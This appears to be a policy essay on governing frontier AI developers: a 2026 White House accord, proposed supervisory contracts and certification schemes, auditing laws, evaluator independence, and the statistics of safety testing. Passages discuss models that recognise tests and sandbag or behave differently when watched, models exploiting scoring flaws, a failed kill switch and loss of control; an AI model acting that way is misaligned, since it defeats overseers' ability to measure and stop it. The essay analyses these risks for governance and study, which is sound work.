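On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
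- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

These norms are almost purely procedural and structural. The signatories did not say how dangerous a model must be before a company holds it back, which may be why companies that disagree about the danger could all sign. In September Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw little need for a coordinated slowdown, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), whereas Amodei had called for one. Both signed, which is some evidence that such rivals can still agree on how to deal with the danger.

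However, the signatories agreed on very little about who would check them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can pick its own. The federal government can also examine models before release under a voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company's internal team and board committee are responsible for seeing that problems get fixed, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release.

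Trump called the accord "morally binding". If it is, it matters whom the companies are bound to. The text makes each company responsible for "its own technology", so most of it reads as six separate pledges to the president or the public, not to one another. If Google hired a lenient auditor, Meta could then hardly say that Google had broken a promise to it. The exception is a promise to meet and establish standards and best practices together, which could grow into a real agreement among competitors, though at first it only obliges them to attend the meetings.

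Still, six leaders have now said publicly that a frontier developer should submit to an outside audit, whether or not the law requires it. A signatory that dropped its auditor would struggle to claim that outsiders had invented the norm. The audit norm is also more definite than agreement on principles usually is, because it is easier to tell whether a company has an auditor than whether it has followed a principle. For example, on 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon gathered at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A developer and a hospital using its model could both endorse this and each think that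 the other should pay.

### A contract that lets an outsider say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that would supply what all three of these arrangements lack. A team inside each developer would have the same access as an employee and could halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive, who could not dismiss them.

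The precedent cited for such a contract is the New York clearing house, through which banks settled payments with one another before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined its books, published what it found, and suspended or expelled the bank if it failed the examination. Its authority to do this came from an agreement among the banks. But an expelled bank lost a service it needed every day, and an AI developer gets nothing comparable from its rivals. A club of developers could withhold its warnings about new threats from an expelled member, but that would mostly endanger the member's customers.

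A supervisor can also have the power to order a stop and fail to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that the supervisor also record its decisions not to act. The technical means of stopping a model must work too. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed in an incident on 20 September, and the model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

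No developer wants to be the only one with a supervisor who can halt its training. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that these powers take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, as with many treaties. This could help even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, two developers each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. Suppose the contract takes effect only if both sign. If only one signs, neither has a supervisor and both still get 1, so the signer loses nothing. If both sign and the supervisor can enforce the contract, both get 3. So each should sign, even if it would rather rush while its rival is careful, because the contract removes that option.

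This kind of contract works less well with more companies. If there are five developers and the contract needs only four to sign, each would prefer to stay out and rush while the other four take care. Requiring all five to sign removes this temptation but lets any one of them block the agreement. Competition law would also have to allow rivals to agree to halt training runs.

The proposal is untested, and three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. In the proposal, the contract is a second stage, after developers have voluntarily published who can stop what. The contract would still need several additions, including rules on how much evidence justifies a stop, how long a stop may last and how a developer can appeal. Developers could agree on an appeal procedure without agreeing about the danger, but they would find it much harder to agree on how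 much evidence justifies a stop.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed another way to win companies' consent in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his scheme, the government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misused their models.

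This gives a company that cares only about profit a reason to sign. If it expects misuse lawsuits to cost 3 and certification to cost 1, it gains 2 by joining. If it expects the lawsuits to cost only 0.5, it should stay out. Certification would therefore attract developers only where courts were fairly likely to hold them liable, and it is far from settled whether developers are liable for harms that a customer commits with a model.

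Unlike a contract among developers, the scheme also protects companies from lawsuits at the expense of the people who might have sued. If criminals used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could lose its claim against the developer without having agreed to the bargain. Good certification might prevent more harm than lawsuits would compensate, but that is a factual question, which the developer and the certifier can't settle by agreeing with each other. The better justification is that a legislature would have to pass the scheme, so the hospital would at least have been represented.

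### Companies that never sign

None of these arrangements binds a company that refuses to join. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a contract is also weakest for its members when it is most needed, because a developer facing a halt to years of work can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a country the contract doesn't reach. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should make supervision a condition of dealing with a developer. This would probably bring more companies in. But the harder it is to refuse, the less a signature counts as consent, and the more the norm needs some other justification.

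Legislation extends a norm without needing each company's consent. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Anthropic backed both bills in August and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them. The framework and register don't by themselves require every developer to hire an auditor, but they stop developers from deciding who counts as one. A company that took no part in the talks about a Standards Authority can't expect the state to accept its own definition of an auditor.

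California may soon go further. A report commissioned by Newsom and published on 18 November recommended putting independent monitors inside AI companies and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would require every frontier AI company operating in the country to allow independent evaluation, under a regulator that could impose significant penalties. There is no draft law yet, and the government hasn't said which companies or models it would cover (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

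If Australia passes such a law, a developer that never accepted outside evaluation would have to accept it to do business there. Choosing to enter the market could plausibly count as consent when the rule applies in one mid-sized country, which a company can stay out of, but much less so if every large market has the same rule. The norm's authority over unwilling companies would then come from the legislature. The contract would have provided experience of what auditors need to see and how long audits take, which lawmakers could use.

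### People who bear the risk without signing

An agreement among developers does not lack authority merely because it affects members of the public who did not consent to it, even though they will suffer much of the harm if a model goes wrong. Two lorry drivers who promise each other to stop for rest every four hours don't need the permission of everyone else on the road, since their promise only makes other people safer. The same is usually true of an agreement to admit evaluators.

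The objection is much stronger when developers use an agreement to justify a risk, because a contract can settle what developers owe one another but can't oblige outsiders to accept the remaining danger. Suppose a model passes the agreed 30-day test, its developer releases it, and criminals use it to attack a water system. Rival developers would have no complaint, since the developer followed the procedure, but the people without water could object that they never accepted 30 days as enough.

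Giving outsiders a part in the procedure partly addresses this. Rosenbacke and colleagues sketch an independent body that would judge whether companies had given real answers about who can stop what. It would have five to seven members, including people from public health, law and investment, and none from a company under review. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its funding. A public health specialist on such a body can't consent on behalf of a city, but they might ask what happens to the water supply, and the developers would have to answer. This also goes some way towards the discussion with affected people that critics found missing from Donaldson and Dunfee's theory. An elected legislature has a better claim to speak for the public, which is another reason to write the most important procedures into law.

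### Evaluators who depend on the companies they check

Developers currently supply most of the access and information that evaluators need, and often the money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on more than who pays for one report. An auditor must also consider whether an unfavourable report will lose it future business. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its analysis of the July break-in, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments. But it has fewer than 50 full-time staff and still needs developers to give it access.

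It is hard to know how much this dependence changes what evaluators are willing to say. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who signed a public statement against Anthropic in November, wrote that many safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding. Hashim and colleagues quote his post, which does not name the groups, so nobody can check the claim. Anthropic itself says that funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom designed the system of independent verification organisations, wants governments to license evaluators, because otherwise they may start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. According to Fladgate, Musk suggested that rival companies test one another's models before release. A rival wouldn't worry about losing the developer's business, but it would have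 a commercial reason to find fault and would learn about a competitor's product.

Even with neutral funding, evaluators would still depend on the company's staff to explain what they are looking at. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside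 safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that remaining staff would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust going beyond what the three researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to continue working with outside assessors. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter.

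OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and the researchers can't prove the company's motive, so an outsider has little basis for deciding between them. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee who works with evaluators could abuse that position. But even if OpenAI is right about all three, other employees may now hesitate before telling an evaluator something awkward. Developers could reduce this problem by contract without agreeing who was right in October. They could specify what staff may tell an evaluator, require written reasons for dismissing anyone who works with one, and give the evaluator a right to ask an independent body to review the dismissal. It would be better to agree on these terms before the next dispute, while no company knows whose employee it will involve.

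### Choices built into a procedure

Developers cannot agree on some procedures without agreeing about the danger, although the argument from contract assumes they can. Suppose the evaluator has not reached a conclusion when the 30 days run out. One rule would let the developer release the model unless the evaluator has objected, while another would make it wait for the evaluator's approval. Both look like rules of procedure, and both treat every company alike. But if evaluators finish in time for only 70% of models, the first rule allows the other 30% to be released without a verdict and the second holds them all back. A developer that thinks disasters are very unlikely will prefer the first rule and one that fears them will prefer the second, so choosing between the rules reopens their disagreement about the danger.

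If everyone knows that a certain evaluator would fail every current model, appointing that evaluator amounts to a ban, and a developer that opposes a ban will oppose the appointment. Developers can agree on a procedure most easily when they can't predict whom it will hurt. This favours signing early, before the evaluators have a record and before any company knows that its next model is likely to fail.

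Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules move discretion into defining and measuring whatever triggers a stop, rather than removing it. Developers still have good reason to accept several terms whatever the evidence turns out to be: the same test for every company, a chance to answer the findings, a written record of who decided and why, and an evaluator whom the company under test can't dismiss. The argument from contract works for norms like these among the companies that sign. It doesn't work for setting the amount of computing power that requires a supervisor's approval, or for deciding what should happen when the evaluator doesn't know. Developers could agree on answers to these questions, but to choose sensible ones they would need some idea of how likely a dangerous model is and how much harm it could do.

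## The evidence that substantive safety norms need

Whoever proposes a norm about what AI developers may release is claiming that the danger will stay acceptably low if developers follow it. That claim can be false even if every developer in the world has signed up to the norm, just as agreeing on a 40-tonne limit doesn't make a bridge strong enough for a 40-tonne lorry. A norm like keeping left on the road is different, because drivers can make it safe by all agreeing to it.

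Suppose all frontier developers agree that they may release any model that correctly answers fewer than half of a set of questions about pathogens. Whether a model below that threshold is harmless depends on what people can do with it, which the agreement does not change. A norm about acceptable risk therefore needs evidence beyond the developers' consent.

People who defend such a norm can show that it is widely recognised or that following it reduces harm, and these two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Donaldson and Dunfee discuss a Korean plant of a global chemical company where workers refused to wear helmets because of local custom. Laws and labour standards could show that most of the world recognises a duty to protect workers, but only injury records or tests on helmets could show that helmets prevent injuries. A norm can have plenty of one kind of evidence and none of the other,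 as when doctors agreed for centuries that bleeding a patient was good treatment for a fever.

### Evidence that people recognise a norm

Donaldson and Dunfee's 1999 book lists eleven types of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, which Scherer reproduces:

- a widespread consensus that the principle is universal
- a place in well-known global industry standards
- support from prominent non-governmental organisations
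- support from regional organisations of governments, such as the OECD
- regular mention in the international media as a global ethical standard
- consistency with the teachings of major religions
- support from global business organisations
- consistency with major philosophies
- general support from an international community of relevant professionals
- consistency with research on universal human values
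- support in the laws of many countries

Evidence of the same types counts against a candidate if it indicates that the candidate is not universal or supports a principle that excludes it. A situation in which applying the candidate would violate a widely recognised human right also counts against it.

None of the evidence on the list is about what happens when people follow a principle. That evidence may still be enough to justify a ban on torture, since nobody needs an experiment to see what the ban achieves, but it is not enough to justify a rule that a model may be released if it scores below 50% on a test.

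Scherer objects that the list is ad hoc. He asks why it has eleven items rather than ten or twelve, and how to weigh them when, for example, industry standards conflict with religious teaching. He also worries that agreement may merely reflect power. That worry is a practical one for AI because developers can produce some of the evidence themselves. If the planned Standards Authority adopted a lenient threshold and other business organisations endorsed it, the threshold would gain support under two of the eleven headings even if no one had tested a model.

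Interpreters of the theory also disagree about what the list is evidence of. Some understand hypernorms as universal principles that hold whether or not people accept them, so convergence is only fallible evidence of a hypernorm. Others think a hypernorm is a general norm of many communities that has converged with the norms of the rest, so convergence is part of what makes it a hypernorm. This second view makes hypernorms less mysterious, but it doesn't help anyone find a safe threshold, because twelve companies that copied a mistake from one another would also have converged.

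### What the safety frameworks have in common

The developers' own safety frameworks have converged a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. In the table below, "model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
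|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

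Every company except Cohere also names biological or chemical weapons among the dangers it covers. These counts reflect the policies at one point in time. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The nine companies with capability thresholds did not develop them independently, so their choices are not nine separate findings that thresholds are useful. METR says that it introduced the idea of frameworks with such thresholds in 2023, and the first company tried one that September. At the Seoul summit the following May, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR has also written example frameworks for developers, which it describes as illustrations and not recommendations. California and the European Union now ask for similar documents. Given these shared influences,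 the companies would probably have ended up with similar headings even if none of them had learned anything about what works.

Adoption by several companies is much stronger evidence that a rule works if each company investigated it independently. Suppose a company that investigates a rule adopts it 80% of the time if the rule works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Each independent adoption then doubles the odds that the rule works, so nine of them multiply the odds by 512. If one company investigated and the other eight copied it, the odds only double.

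Imitation can be useful, since a shared format makes frameworks easier to compare, and a company may copy a rule because it has read the reasons for it and agrees with them. But outsiders can distinguish such agreement from mere copying only if companies publish their reasons. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five of the frameworks (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta) with international risk management standards and found that companies rarely justify the thresholds they chose. Anthropic was among the most explicit, explaining that it loosely modelled its levels on the American government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. That explains the format, but not why a particular capability belongs at a particular level.

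The standards normally define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The frameworks mostly describe a capability instead, without spelling out how it relates to likelihood and severity, so a reader can't tell whether a company's "high" level for cyberattacks is as dangerous as its "high" level for biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues note that the standards are often abstract, were not written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly to keep up with it. But industries have used the standards for decades and have seen how they performed, while capability thresholds don't yet have such a record.

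The frameworks also differ most in how they set their risk thresholds, which is where they would need to be most definite. In the excerpts that METR collects, OpenAI's "high" biological threshold is meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a baseline that excludes generative AI, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds half a percentage point to what the best existing model offers. A developer that compares its model with its rivals' will find only a small increase each time, even though ten releases raise the novice's chance to 6%.

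Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, because several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

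Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, which covers who decides and who checks, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. This gives some support for treating procedural and structural norms differently from substantive ones. The support is limited because the scores depend on the researchers' judgement and measure what companies have written down rather than what they do.

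### How many tests a safety claim needs

To show that a norm reduces harm, developers need evidence about their models and safeguards. Suppose a norm allows a release only if the safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attempts to get forbidden help. A developer makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

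For *p* = 1%, that is about 4.9%. So if the safeguards failed 1% of the time or more, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. This is what it means to say that the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, if *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

Stricter limits require many more trials. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Yet 1 in 10,000 isn't an especially strict limit for a popular product. At that rate, if people make a million attempts to misuse the model, about 100 will succeed. Someone who makes 10,000 separate attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

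Aviation has a much stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Demonstrating this by flying would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together.

Developers could try the same with layers of safeguards. If a model wrongly agrees to 1 in 100 harmful requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 harmful answers, only 1 in 10,000 harmful requests gets through both. A few hundred tests of each layer could support that figure, but only if the layers fail independently. If the same trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats both, the combined failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Attackers look for such tricks, which is a problem aircraft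 designers don't have with wings and engines.

### When more tests do not help

The trials must be independent too. Suppose the 300 attempts are really 30 ideas, each worded in ten ways. If the wording makes no difference, the developer has run 30 trials, and a clean result only puts the failure rate below about 9.5%. If wording matters somewhat, the answer lies in between. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

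*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of versions of each idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the limit is about 5%. Thirty new ideas would do more to lower it than another 300 rewordings of the old ones.

A developer can also get a clean test result by testing enough versions of a model. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and releases one that completes 300 trials without a failure. Each version has only a 4.9% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The published result would look the same as one from a developer that tested a single version. A procedural norm that requires developers to register their tests in advance and report all of them can help. It would not settle what failure rate is acceptable, but it would make the evidence about a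 model's failure rate more useful.

A further problem, peculiar to AI, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might refuse requests it would otherwise accept, or conceal a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. If its failure rate in ordinary use is *f*, its rate in tests is only 0.1*f*. The developer's 300 clean trials put the rate in tests below 1%, and therefore put *f* below only 10%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its failure rate in ordinary use, however many the developer runs.

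The developer then needs a different kind of evidence. It can make tests harder to distinguish from real work, look inside the model for signs that it recognizes tests, or monitor what the model does after a limited release. For hidden capabilities, it can train or equip the model to do as well as possible before testing it. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities, although a capability threshold means little without that intention. None of these methods gives a number as simple as 3/*n*. A developer that reported "below 1%" without discussing whether the model recognized the tests would be claiming much more than it knew.

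### A biology trial and three time horizons

Even careful measurement can leave a norm's central question unanswered. In 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of a scenario unusually close to what developers fear. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks resembling the reconstruction of a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

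These percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other, so they don't show that AI gives novices no useful help. A rough calculation puts the effect of AI anywhere from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, so the trial could not rule out that AI help nearly doubled the success rate. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need around 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had. The trial does count against the idea that these models made the work easy for novices, since about 95% of the people using them did not finish.

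Developers' own findings sound more alarming. METR reports that OpenAI judged an early 2025 system called deep research, before it added safeguards, to be "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same period, using trials with novices, biology questions and tasks on acquiring pathogens. These findings don't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, because much of the developers' evidence concerns what a model knows, whereas the laboratory trial measured what people managed to do with it. For example, someone may get an excellent written answer from a model and still contaminate the cell culture.

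A norm based only on tests of what models know would probably hold back some harmless models, but waiting for laboratory trials would mean always relying on evidence about older models. The participants worked with models from the summer of 2025, and developers had released considerably stronger ones by the time the results came out. The sensible course is to use quick knowledge tests to decide which models need caution now, and slower trials to find out how well those tests predict what people can do. If trials kept finding no effect from models that scored very well on the tests, developers would have good reason to raise the score at which caution is required.

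METR's work on longer tasks illustrates a different difficulty, that measurements of the same model can conflict. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Developers could base a norm on this, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above a week. But in 2026 METR arrived at three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

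The same test runs can support different figures, depending on what the evaluator counts as success. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of a certain length. It completes 45 as intended, fails 40, and gets the other 15 marked correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Its success rate is 60% if those 15 count as successes, 45% if they count as failures, and 53% if they are left out. The horizon is therefore above this length under the first and third methods and below it under the second. None of these methods is simply a mistake. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do should probably count the exploits as failures. Someone who worries about what the model could do if it stopped cooperating may want to treat them as signs of ability.

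A norm that mentioned only "the time horizon" would let each developer choose the figure that suits it. If developers agreed on one method in advance, their results would be comparable, but the agreement would not show that the method predicts danger. To show that, somebody would have to check whether models with longer horizons cause more serious incidents or find more ways around their safeguards.

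### Acting before the evidence is in

Good evidence takes time, so developers have to decide what to do in the meantime. One answer is to wait, because a rule made in ignorance can do harm and may not work. If developers agreed on a threshold that later proved unrelated to danger, they would have held back useful models needlessly, and people might trust the next warning less. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and a group of other AI researchers called for policy based on a scientific understanding of AI's risks and of what reduces them. They also wanted more transparency and monitoring to supply that understanding, so they were not recommending simply waiting.

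Critics reply that a high standard of evidence favours whoever benefits from delay. Stephen Casper and two colleagues made this argument in 2025, citing tobacco and fossil fuel companies that called for more research long after there were good grounds for concern. These precedents don't show that today's doubts about AI are equally insincere, and the evidence linking smoking to cancer in the 1960s was much stronger than anything yet available on catastrophic risks from AI. But Casper and his colleagues concluded, more modestly, that policy should first aim to produce the missing evidence. This is hard to dispute when developers control most of the access to that evidence, since a company that refuses to let outsiders study its models can't fairly object that nobody has proved them dangerous.

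Waiting also makes sense only if there will be a chance to learn from what goes wrong. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. Stelling and colleagues note that some harms from AI, such as a biological attack or a loss of control over autonomous systems, could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn by trial and error. Learning from experience still works reasonably well for lesser harms. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found incidents it had missed. A norm could therefore require less evidence to restrict models that might do something irreversible than to restrict models that might cause an ordinary accident.

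This is close to the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. That version is fairly modest, because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing but does not set how much must be done, and it still requires the measures to be cost-effective.

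A stronger version of the precautionary principle would forbid any release until the developer had shown the model to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strong versions of the principle in general, because both action and inaction carry risks and the principle, taken literally, would forbid both. For example, holding back a model that finds flaws in hospital software could leave hospitals open to attack, so the developer would have to show that withholding it was safe too. If "safe" means a failure rate like aviation's, no developer could demonstrate it by testing, especially with a model that recognises tests. A supporter could reply that this is a reason not to build such models yet. That position is consistent, but the supporter would still have to argue that the danger outweighs what people would lose, which requires estimating both.

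The dispute over evidence is narrower than it looks, because some of the knowledge said to be missing already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into three groups: those where researchers lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established ways of managing risk, and those where people broadly agree about what to do but have not done it properly. More research is a good response to a lack of consensus, but the need for it doesn't excuse failing to do what is already widely recommended. For example, new discoveries about AI are unlikely to change the advice that a company should clearly record who may stop a release.

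Developers can also agree in advance on what they will do when particular evidence arrives. Stelling and colleagues describe this as an if-then relationship. If a model reaches a certain level on a measure of danger, the developer's safeguards must reach a certain level on a measure of effectiveness, or the developer must stop. Sceptics can accept such a rule because they think models will never reach that level of danger, and people who are more worried get protection if models do. This only works if the conditions are definite, because a developer could keep a vaguely worded promise whatever the evidence showed. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause.

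When the evidence never becomes clear enough to trigger anything, developers could still release in stages, for example to a thousand vetted users before the public, and use the evidence from each stage to decide on the next. This works for dangers that would show up among a thousand people, but does little for a danger that comes from one determined attacker in ten million, or from a model that behaves well until it has more freedom. In those cases, a norm could reasonably require stronger evidence from other tests before letting a developer rely on staged release.

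### How much risk is tolerable

Suppose all these problems were solved, and two developers agreed that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, so the expected number of deaths is ten. They also agree that the model would save 100 lives through better medicine. One developer would release it because it would save more people than it would be expected to kill. The other would not, because the people who might die never accepted the risk, and because it thinks a single disaster on that scale is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. More testing would not settle this disagreement, since they already agree on the facts.

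The objection is therefore that a substantive norm can't rest on evidence alone. Evidence can show that a model's safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts, but not that this rate is acceptable. Even aviation's limit depends on a judgement. American regulators started from the historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems. They decided that new designs should be no worse, which allowed one accident caused by the systems per ten million hours. They then assumed that those systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance among them, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each. The accident record couldn't settle how much risk passengers should have to accept, and regulators could have chosen to demand aircraft ten times safer and have fewer flights.

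Judgements like this also enter into the evidence itself. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide how strong the evidence has to be, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Choosing the 95% confidence level in the earlier examples was such a decision, and no experiment can show which level is right. Someone who thought a mistake would be terrible might want 99%, which would raise the number of clean trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 46,000.

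A defender of the claim about substantive norms should accept the objection and claim only that evidence is necessary for such a norm, not that it is sufficient. Evidence is still useful when a value judgement is also needed, because most disputes among developers, unlike the one between the two who agreed on every fact, are partly about facts. Rivals with identical values could put the chance of a dangerous model at 1% and 20%, and better evidence would bring their estimates closer together. Evidence also rules out many positions whatever someone's values are. For example, a developer that claims to tolerate no more than one failure in 10,000 can't justify a release with only 300 tests.

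Restated this way, the claim also depends more on consent than the bridge comparison suggested. Engineers can work out how often a bridge of a given strength would collapse, but how often is too often is partly for the people who will cross it to decide. Many of the people an AI model puts at risk will never use it, and developers can't consent for them.

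## What makes a norm presumptive and when it gives way

Developers can agree on a deadline for evaluators before anyone knows whether it gives them enough time, and they often have to choose a safety threshold before they have good evidence. Norms made this way will sometimes be wrong. The third part of the claim, that shared norms bind presumptively, allows for such mistakes.

More exactly, a norm that requires developers to do something in certain circumstances is presumptive if

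1. a developer in those circumstances must do it without anyone first proving that it is best in this case,
2. some reasons would be good enough to permit an exception, and
3. the developer has to show that it has such a reason, and must follow the norm if this remains unclear.

An absolute rule, such as the ban on torture, lacks the second feature, because no reason is good enough to justify breaking it. A rule of thumb lacks the first and third. For example, an engineer might avoid releasing software on Fridays because few colleagues will be around if it breaks. The engineer can still release on a Friday whenever that looks better, and owes nobody an explanation.

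A presumptive norm is closer to a prima facie duty, a term the philosopher W. D. Ross introduced in 1930. On his view, a promise gives someone a real duty to keep it, unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. A man who misses lunch with a friend to help the victims of an accident does the right thing, though he still owes his friend something for the broken promise. But Ross was describing how duties weigh against one another, and he didn't assign a burden of proof. The man can decide for himself which duty is weightier, whereas a developer who wants to depart from a presumptive norm has to convince someone else that the departure is justified.

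Philosophers also disagree about how a moral principle can have exceptions. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, contrasts two accounts. On one, the principle contains "unless" clauses that specify when it doesn't apply. On the other, it only identifies something that counts for or against an act. A rule requiring outside evaluation could likewise list its exceptions or treat a missing evaluation as a strong reason against release. A list is easier to enforce but will omit emergencies that nobody foresaw, so developers probably need to combine the two approaches.

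### Outweighing a norm and removing its ground

A reason can defeat a norm either by supporting a different action or by removing the reason to follow the norm. The philosopher John Pollock drew a similar distinction for beliefs. If a wall looks red, you have a reason to think it is red. If a reliable friend tells you it is white, you have a reason to think otherwise. If you learn instead that a red lamp is shining on it, you lose your original reason, but you have no new evidence that the wall is any other colour.

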